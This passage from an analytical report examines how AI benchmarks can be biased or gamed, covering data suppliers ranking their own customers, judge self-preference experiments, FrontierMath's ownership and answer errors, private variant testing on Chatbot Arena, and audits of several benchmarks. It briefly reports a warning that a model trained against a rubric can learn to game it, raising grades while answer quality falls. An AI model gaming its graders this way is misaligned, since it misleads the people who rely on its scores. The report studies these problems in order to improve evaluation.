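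Suppliers openly name their famous customers because those names attract others. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, reproduced a web page that showed OpenAI and Cohere as customers of Scale AI while it was also ranking their models. On its home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, Scale AI claims that 90% of the leading builders of generative AI use its services, and names Meta as a customer.

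This kind of disclosure helps with sales but does little for someone reading a ranking. The reader needs to know which of the ranked developers buy from the supplier, whether they buy data on the subject of the test, and roughly how much they spend. Scale AI disclosed none of this when it announced SEAL and Showdown. If nearly all the leading developers are customers, how much each one spends matters more than whether it is a customer. Developers' launch tables usually give only the benchmark's name and the scores.

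### How selling data could distort a test

A supplier that embarrasses a large customer may lose that customer's business. In principle, a poor ranking for Google's models could have put 17% of Scale AI's revenue at risk. Garages that tested cars' emissions faced a similar temptation to please customers. An AI evaluator can please a customer without falsifying anything, by choosing to test skills at which the customer's model is strong or by allowing an exception for an important launch.

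A supplier's test can also be biased when the supplier has no wish to please its customers and no questions have leaked. Suppose a lawyer believes that a good contract review opens with a summary of the main risks. She writes training examples that do this, and the supplier sells them to a developer. She later writes a rubric for the supplier's legal test that gives two points for such a summary. The developer's model earns both points because it learned from her examples to open this way, while an equally sound review that lists the risks clause by clause earns neither.

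Scale AI's voters and data workers overlap in a comparable way. Gu (2025) explained in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the votes come from people who contribute to Outlier, the company's platform for data work. Gu presented this as a strength because Scale AI can verify each voter's country, profession, education and age. But a developer that buys ratings from Outlier contributors may be training its model on the tastes of the same group that later ranks it. Those tastes can include a strong preference for longer answers. In Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Scale AI adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time, but it can adjust only for preferences it has identified and measured.

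Scale Labs, the company's research arm, warned in September 2026 that a model trained against a rubric can learn to game it, so that its grades keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. If a supplier sells practice rubrics that resemble its test rubrics, a customer's model could learn to game the test in the same way.

Knowledge of the test may also reach the people who sell data. Scale AI has promised never to give "outside parties" the votes behind its Showdown rankings, or similar data collected within the past 60 days. It can still sell similar data that is older. The delay may not be good protection, because voters' liking for long, well-formatted answers probably lasts more than two months. Scale AI also did not define "outside parties," so readers can't tell whether the term includes Meta.

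Scale AI described the commercial role of its rankings in an undated job advertisement, *Senior AI Product Manager, Leaderboard*. The manager would match proposals for new leaderboards to "customer demand, market opportunities, and company strategy", work directly with leading developers, support the sales teams and look for leaderboard products that could create new revenue. The duties also included setting up procedures to protect the integrity of the evaluations and make them auditable. One person would therefore be responsible for both the integrity of a test and its commercial success, the kind of arrangement that Congress tried to restrict in accounting.

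A supplier can use a test to advertise its data even if the test favours no customer. Showing that every leading model fails at some kind of legal or financial work creates demand for training data on that work. If a customer's next model then scores higher, the supplier can cite the improvement as proof that its data are effective. Below the announcement of Showdown, Scale AI asked readers, "Ready to break through your data bottleneck?" and offered to match them with experts. In December 2025, *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) announced new annual awards for the models that did best in Scale AI's rankings, giving the winners something to advertise too.

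Unlike the wish to please a customer, this incentive encourages a supplier to make tests difficult for everyone, at least at first, and to concentrate on skills for which it has experts to hire out. Difficult tests are useful, especially when models have mastered the older ones. But the supplier then chooses subjects partly by what it can sell, and a risk for which nobody buys training data may go untested.

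### An invented example: 3 points from practice material

Suppose a data supplier runs a test of 200 tasks. Model A solves 122 of them (61%), model B solves 120 (60%) and model C solves 118 (59%). The supplier also sells practice material that resembles 60 of the tasks (30%) without copying any of them.

C's developer buys the material. C then solves 42 of the 60 similar tasks, up from 36, an improvement of 10 percentage points. It still solves 82 of the other 140. Its total rises from 118 (59%) to 124 (62%), and it moves from third place to first. The 3-point gain in the overall score equals the similar tasks' share of the test, 30%, multiplied by the 10-point improvement on them.

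The effect depends heavily on how many of the tasks resemble the practice material. If only 20 did, the same improvement would add one point and C would tie with B. If all three developers bought the material and benefited equally, the ranking would not change, but every score would overstate general ability by 3 points. A buyer that required at least 60% would then accept C, which it would otherwise have rejected.

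A 3-point difference is weak evidence anyway. With 200 tasks, the 95% interval around C's new score runs from about 55% to 68%, so the test can't reliably separate the three models. Scale AI accounts for this in Showdown by ranking each model according to how many competitors are clearly ahead of it. But a confidence interval does not correct for practice material that helps one competitor, and a larger test would make the biased result look more certain.

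C may also have become a better model. Someone outside the supplier could check this by writing 60 new tasks on the same subjects in a different style. If C also did 10 points better on those, its developer bought useful training, but if the improvement disappeared, C had mostly learned the supplier's way of setting and marking tasks. To run this check, the outsider would need to know which of the original tasks resembled the material the supplier had sold.

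### What experiments have measured

Bansal and Maini tried to measure the effect of shared experts on a ranking. They invented two data suppliers, Alpha and Beta, and used GPT-4o to play Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play Beta's. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, so neither supplier had obviously better experts.

Each supplier answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's. Both copies then answered a separate set of 805 questions, and each supplier compared the two sets of answers. Neither supplier gave its customer any information about the test questions, so Bansal and Maini considered this the most benign version of the problem.

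| Judge | Preferred the model trained by Alpha | Preferred the model trained by Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved the result by 11.6 percentage points, much more than chance would be likely to produce in about 800 comparisons. On the Elo scale used in chess, Alpha's customer scored 1,003 with Alpha as judge and 959 with Beta, a difference of 44 points. Close rivals are often less than 44 points apart. In the first Showdown ranking, for instance, the leader was 19 points ahead of the runner-up, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 53% of their direct comparisons.

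The experiment shows that the two judges disagreed, but not which of them was biased. The researchers calculated a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggested that the two models might judge in different ways. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. The researchers divided it by the 721 votes that the two judges together gave Alpha's customer to get GPT-4o's figure, and by the 885 votes that they gave Beta's to get Claude's. If the two trained models were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude favoured its own. If Beta's customer really was better, Claude may have been right and GPT-4o may have been too generous to Alpha's. Human judges with no link to either supplier would have helped to settle this.

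*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader set of experiments on language models that grade related models. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same prompts. The researchers trained small Mistral and Qwen models, the students, on those answers and then had the three teachers judge the students on two public benchmarks. They compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under that teacher and one other.

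When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, students scored higher when judged by their own teacher, by roughly a quarter of that average. The same calculation on Bansal and Maini's figures gives about 12%. With GPT-4o and Llama as judges, however, the effect was close to zero. A judge from the same family as the teacher also tended to favour the student, though less strongly. The bias was large when students were trained to imitate the teacher's answers, and it disappeared when the prompt merely included a few of those answers as examples.

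These studies show that a grader can favour a model trained on the grader's own work even when nobody leaks the questions, but not how large the effect would be at a real supplier. It should be weaker there, because a supplier employs thousands of people whose habits differ, while a single language model has a consistent style. A frontier developer also mixes data from many sources, whereas the student models in these studies received all their additional training from one teacher. On the other hand, a real supplier may sell a customer tasks and rubrics that closely resemble the test, which neither study included. Tests that check an answer automatically, for instance by running the model's code, depend less on a grader's preferences, but a model can still benefit from practice on similar tasks.

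No public evidence shows that a data supplier has rigged a test, so the case against supplier-run tests rests on incentives, experiments with simulated suppliers and evidence from older kinds of auditing. When Bansal and Maini described the effect, they said they did not see it in Scale AI's rankings. They could not check for a small effect, because they could not compare the private questions with the data Scale AI had sold, or each developer's score with what it had spent. Maini worked for DatologyAI, a company that helps developers select training data, so he had a commercial connection to the field he was criticising.

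### The suppliers' case

Suppliers can answer that public tests are unreliable, and Scale AI has produced some of the better evidence. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Surge AI had helped to collect. It became a standard benchmark. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, and tested models on both sets. A model that had really learned to solve such problems should have done about equally well on each.

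Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the leading frontier models showed little sign of this, and even the models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen. The study supports using new, private questions, but it doesn't show that all high scores on public tests are meaningless.

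Scale AI benefited from this finding, because it used GSM1k for the mathematics ranking in its new private leaderboards. But the method was sound, and other researchers have reported similar results. Bansal and Maini cite several studies in which models did much worse on altered versions of GSM8K. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from a competition website and none of ten recent ones.

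Economic theory also offers some support for secrecy. Truong and colleagues describe testing as a game in which the examiner sets the rules and the developer then decides where to spend its effort. A developer that knows exactly what counts can concentrate on that and neglect everything else. In one model they discuss, the examiner announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the tasks, so the people being assessed have to spread their effort. This produces a better result than any fully transparent scheme under certain conditions, including that the people assessed dislike risk and know more than the examiner about their own strengths. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can work better in other models, particularly if developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

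Cost is another argument for having suppliers run the tests. University researchers can rarely afford to hire hundreds of doctors or lawyers to write questions, and a private test needs new questions as old ones leak. Suppliers already recruit these experts and check their qualifications. In October 2026 Scale AI released DistressBench, which contains 718 conversations by clinicians about suicide and self-harm. Many such tests might not exist if no supplier or developer paid for them.

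Concern for their reputations also gives suppliers some reason to test fairly. A ranking that readers believed to be rigged would be worthless as advertising, and Scale AI has several competing customers who would object if it favoured one of them. Customers left quickly because of the Meta deal, but that deal was reported around the world. A slight overlap between practice material and test tasks would not attract such attention, and concern for their reputations did not keep Gujarat's audit firms honest.

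### Keeping the questions private and the design public

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring method. The design covers the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the exam many American students take before university. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Testing specialists also check how individual questions perform and whether they are fair. Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer's computers can store every question, while a student forgets most of them. They recommend replacing private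 questions regularly and limiting how often a model is tested on them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly keeps the images for its facial recognition tests private, but publishes its procedures, results and error analyses. Truong and colleagues regard SEAL as more secretive in design. Scale AI publishes the general subjects of the tests and describes its methods, but withholds many specifics.

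Publishing a test's design would let outsiders challenge the supplier's definition of, say, good legal reasoning and ask for evidence that high scores predict good work. It would also discourage the supplier from changing a definition to suit a customer. But Truong and colleagues' proposal is unclear about scoring rules, which it counts as private content in some passages and as public design in others. This matters for a test like APEX, where the rubric is both the scoring rule and the clearest statement of what counts as good work. Publishing the rubric would help developers train for the test, but outsiders could hardly judge the test's validity without it.

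A more basic difficulty is that a supplier that followed the proposal exactly, and kept the questions secret from developers, would still know them itself while selling training data to the companies taking the test. By contrast, the institute that tests facial recognition sells nothing to the vendors. Bansal and Maini address this conflict more directly, recommending that separate organisations carry out training and evaluation. Short of that, they suggest a barrier between departments, like those that financial firms must maintain, and a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which an evaluator declares its business with the developers it tests.

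A supplier could easily publish a declaration beside every ranking without revealing any test questions. A barrier between departments would be harder for outsiders to verify. It would also require different experts to write the tests and the training data, which would reduce the efficiency that makes suppliers attractive as examiners.

### The Mercor breach

The risk of concentrating so much knowledge in one company became clearer in the spring of 2026. Hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects software to AI services, and Mercor confirmed it was among the thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed developers' training methods as well as personal data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Meta suspended its work with Mercor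 indefinitely. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) the company had acted promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators, but did not comment on whether anyone had taken or misused customers' data.

By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs said the breach had exposed contractors' sensitive information, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, they also made a claim more relevant to testing, that Mercor had trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputed the claims and called them speculative.

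If that allegation were true, it would show that one company's information could reach another's model through a supplier, but not that test questions had done so. No public report indicates that the hackers obtained private questions from APEX. But a supplier that trains models for several developers and also tests them holds both its clients' secrets and test questions, and a single breach could compromise both. Hackers could still steal questions from an examiner that sold no training data, but it would hold fewer of its clients' secrets.

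### Who can hold a supplier to account

The supplier's staff can read a private leaderboard's questions and grading, as can any reviewer or government partner the supplier admits. A published test such as APEX-Agents is much easier to inspect, but an outsider still can't compare its tasks with the training material the supplier has sold, because that material is part of private business deals. An auditor looking for a conflict of interest would need to see the tasks, the training material, and the list of customers and payments. No law or standard that applied to these tests in 2025 gave anyone the right to see all of these.

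The supplier also decides whether to correct its test. In September 2026 Scale AI acknowledged that tests built from public software projects have limitations, but it released a second version of SWE-bench Pro and chose to keep improving the benchmark rather than retire it. Researchers can pressure the owner of an open test to fix errors by publishing them, but they can't do this for questions they have never seen. No one has a duty to notify hospitals or law firms that bought a model based on the old score.

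Contractors have been able to sue Mercor because they dealt with it directly and say it harmed them. Developers can rely on whatever their contracts provide. A hospital that chose a model after reading a free leaderboard would probably have a much weaker case. It would have no contract with the supplier, and it would have to prove that the ranking was wrong and that the error caused the harm. The supplier could reply that it never recommended the model for that hospital's patients.

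A government that commissions a test is in a stronger position because it can ask to read the questions, demand a list of the company's customers as a condition of the work, and end the collaboration. It can do this only for the tests in which it takes part. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, worked with Scale AI on a benchmark of 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced the benchmark in November 2026, with results for 19 models.

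Nobody appoints the publisher of an ordinary leaderboard, so nobody can dismiss it. Data suppliers that rank models have no equivalent of Gujarat's pollution board or the US accounting overseer to discipline them. In practice, their customers have the most power over them. Google and Meta showed that a developer worried about its secrets can withdraw its business within days. A developer that disliked its ranking could do the same without having to tell the public why.

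## Outside checks of the benchmarks themselves, 2025 to 2026

A buyer who can't see a test's questions has to hope someone else has checked them. Several of the benchmarks that developers cite most often were checked closely in 2025 and 2026, and each had serious faults. One of the earliest disputes was about who owned a benchmark.

### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. To keep the problems secret, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them into online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

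On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI marketed o3 as solving 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A forum post drew attention to that line, and in January 2025 Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set whose solutions Epoch AI was withholding. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

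The company that claimed the record owned the test, could see most of the answers and had produced the score itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that he believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

Epoch AI's accounts of the secrecy differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the forum post that the contract had "specifically prevented" disclosure of the funding source and OpenAI's access. Epoch AI later clarified that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, but needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Both accounts could be true if the contract only barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu conceded that the mathematicians deserved to know who might see their work, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

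He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some readers wanted the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise. Others pointed out that a developer who can run a test as often as it likes can benefit without training on it, by trying many small changes to a model and keeping those that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do this, because they did not have the problems.

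### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch AI responded by withholding some solutions, and later some whole problems, from OpenAI. By 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the main part of the benchmark, but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had never received the other 20. Epoch AI then compared how OpenAI's models did on each group.

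| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

A model that had memorised the solutions should have done better on the problems in the middle column. The opposite happened in Tier 4, and Epoch AI concluded in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting".

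This is reassuring, but the comparison can't detect a modest advantage. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would hide any benefit from having seen the others. Comparing scores on the same two groups for models from other developers, which had seen neither, would help show whether this is the case. In Tiers 1 to 3, there is a 10-point gap in favour of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found this gap statistically insignificant, but with only 53 held-out solutions, its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 points.

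Epoch AI has since become more open about its clients. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* begins with a notice that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch AI kept editorial control. Readers can now see the conflict of interest, but Epoch AI still does commissioned work for companies whose models it ranks.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

A secret test can also contain errors. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. It corrected errors as it came across them. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, it found two faulty Tier 4 problems and raised the scores of five model versions or settings.

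In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose to 42% after people checked the flags. The corrected version came out on June 12, nineteen months after the benchmark was announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

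Outside mathematicians could not have found most of these errors, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. OpenAI could read most of the questions and answers, but it had no duty to look for mistakes. Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for improvements to FrontierMath. One reader of the forum post estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build.

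Scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, put GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different dates and partly from a secondary leaderboard. A score of 35% is about 17 problems out of 48. If the model had gained all 12 corrected problems, and had solved none of the seven that Epoch AI removed, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, but only if almost every one raised the model's score. Differences between the two runs probably contributed too.

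As with the regraded HealthBench answers, the errors mattered less for choosing between models than for applying a fixed threshold. If a policy had required action at a score of 50% on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 would have been well below that threshold in the spring and well above it in June.

Even with a correct answer key, a problem may not test what its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. The answer was correct, but reaching it this way tested literature search more than the author had intended.

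### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, like Scale AI's Showdown, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, so it has no answer key that could contain errors. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi)). Chatbot Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to an Elo-like scale. This method assumes that each published score is an unbiased estimate of one model's strength.

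Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing broke this assumption. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. They had become suspicious in late 2024, when the site seemed to show one of their models less often than competitors' models. They asked the site's organisers and learned that some developers were testing several versions of a model in private.

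As a participant, Cohere could see the prompts its own models received, but not its competitors' private tests. The researchers therefore collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked the models to identify themselves. The site automatically discards a vote when a model reveals its identity, so the team could count anonymous models without affecting the ranking. As a further precaution, they voted only for ties. The study also used published data and records the organisers had shared with Cohere, and in total covered about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers.

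*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when a separate ranking for models that handle images was included. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. The abstract of the conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Another problem was that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters, not the one it had released for download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version and announced changes to their rules.

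### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each variant's score differs from its true level by chance, roughly following a normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard errors above the true level. The probability that all 27 scores are below that point is Φ(x)²⁷, which equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, so x is about 1.95. The highest score therefore has an even chance of being more than 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected highest score exceeds the expected single score whenever there are at least two entries and any chance variation.

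A model's Arena score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. After 2,000 votes the standard error is about 8 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would look about 16 points better than it is.

The Cohere team tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

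Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs the ranking, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not show a real difference. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose to publish only the higher of two scores benefits even when the difference is due to chance.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so Arena's figure is plausible if only chance is at work. The simulated gains are larger because the variants differed in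 actual strength, and a developer that tests more of them is more likely to find a strong one.

Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a ranking like this identifies the variant that wins the most votes, which can be very different from the model people get, as it was with the customised Llama 4.

Arena also says that fresh votes quickly remove the bias. They reduce the part due to chance, but if the published score combines 2,000 votes from the test with 2,000 later ones, half of that part remains, or about 8 points for the best of 27 variants. Arena planned to mark scores as "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The best of ten equally good variants would still start about 12 points too high, without a warning.

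In an earlier response, the organisers said they published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed, because a developer could still see dozens of private scores before choosing which model to release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several variants, subject to its capacity. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere had tested nine such models itself.

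### Who received the voters' data

A developer whose models appear more often on Chatbot Arena receives more of the prompts that voters write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together 8.9%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

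Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The paper's figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

This matters because the prompts make useful training material. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve their general knowledge.

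Arena correctly pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment did not measure a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. But the Arena team published ArenaHard, whose results correlate closely with the human ranking. The experiment suggests that volunteers' votes and prompts can help the ranked companies prepare, much as a data supplier's practice material can.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing on Chatbot Arena, although the organisers officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry method can compare two models that were never matched directly, provided both were matched against the same other models under similar conditions. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model's score reflects an older mix of prompts. In a simulation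 with four models, removing one halfway through such a shift changed the order of the others. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, and the organisers favoured questions that leading models got wrong. This kept the test difficult, but it also made questions with wrong answer keys more likely to be accepted, because a model that answered one correctly would appear to have failed.

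Most of the questions were public, so outsiders could check them. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It had searched the literature with its own AI system and then asked experts to review a sample. The result was also good publicity for FutureHouse's system, but anyone with the right training could look up the same papers.

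The exam's makers did their own review and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The two figures measure different things, since a published paper can contradict an answer that a specialist would still defend. Even the lower figure is large for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points. The makers said they would keep revising the questions.

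### OpenAI audits two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 by having software developers screen the tasks of an older benchmark. In February 2026 the company reported that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and that 59.4% of them had flawed tests that the screening had missed and that rejected correct solutions. It also reported that some of the benchmark's tasks were in the training data of leading models.

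OpenAI chose the 138 tasks where tests were most likely to reject correct solutions, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The audit also could not show how often tests accept bad code. Models usually pass tasks with that flaw, so few of them would have been among the 138.

OpenAI recommended that developers use Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and reported that about 30% of 731 tasks were broken. Scale AI released a second version of the benchmark in September.

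OpenAI's models are ranked on both tests, so it could gain by discrediting a test on which a competitor leads, or by explaining away its models' failures. Its audits are still useful, because the tasks are public and a competitor could recheck them. But OpenAI chose which benchmark to audit and when, and it endorsed SWE-bench Pro in February without first finding the faults it reported in July.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

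These audits all checked whether a test marked answers correctly or ranked models fairly. *Measuring What Matters*, published in November 2025, examined whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to. Andrew Bean and his colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Bean also led the British study of people using chatbots for medical advice.

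"Measuring What Matters" found that many benchmarks claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or widely accepted definition of it. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark can also mix the ability in question with something else. For example, if a logic puzzle requires the answer in an unusual format, a model may fail because of the format, and correcting the answer key would not fix that.

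The team recommended that benchmark authors define the ability they are testing, choose tasks that represent it, report uncertainty and justify their claims. Because the team worked from published papers, it could review far more tests than an audit of individual questions could. It could not require the authors behind any of the 445 benchmarks to make changes.

### Why these checks happened

| Benchmark | Who checked it | What made the check possible | How long the fault had stood | What changed |
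|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, ownership | A forum writer and contributors | Changes to a public paper and conversations with contributors | About two months | Epoch AI disclosed the terms |
| FrontierMath, errors | Epoch AI | Its own private problems | Up to 19 months | Corrected problems and new scores |
| Chatbot Arena | Researchers led by Cohere | A participant's data and repeated visits to the site | Over a year, if private testing began with the March 2024 rules | Some new labels and clearer rules |
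| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse, then its makers | Public questions | Six months | The makers reviewed and revised questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Public tasks | 18 months | OpenAI advised developers to stop using it |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | Public tasks | About ten months | Scale AI released a second version |
| 445 academic benchmarks | Bean and colleagues | Published papers | Varied | Recommendations only |

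No law, contract or professional standard required any of these checks, or required anyone to trace decisions based on the old scores. Cohere thought the ranking treated it unfairly, FutureHouse had a tool to demonstrate, and OpenAI was competing on the tests it audited. These motives influenced which tests got attention, though they do not make the findings wrong. A benchmark that every developer does well on, or that no competitor cares about, may never be audited.

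Outsiders found errors in Humanity's Last Exam within months because they could read the questions. They couldn't do the same for FrontierMath, so its errors went undetected until its maker reviewed the test again. Publishing every question would have risked the kind of contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but independent specialists could review a private test under a confidentiality agreement before anyone reports a score. For FrontierMath, such a review would have required OpenAI's written permission.

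## Rules and standards for outside evaluators, 2025 to mid-2026

OpenAI and Epoch AI decided by private contract who could see FrontierMath and who could check it. From 2025, researchers, regulators and evaluators began writing general rules about who should build such tests, who is qualified to run them and what access developers should give evaluators. Only the European Union's rules have a regulator to enforce them.

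### Deciding who should write a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to develop a test. A government institute can do the work alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of developers, but is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators. It can also work with outside experts, which brings in rare skills but takes coordination. A public body, foundation or AI company can give grants to academics and non-profits. These grantees are freer to experiment and can repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality. Finally, the model's developer can write the test, which is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

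The authors announced nine criteria for choosing between these options, although their text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work requires classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how important it is to prevent the harm, and so to have a test writer who wants to prevent it

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
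- what it costs
- what technical skills it takes
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works

The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is, which may be the missing ninth.

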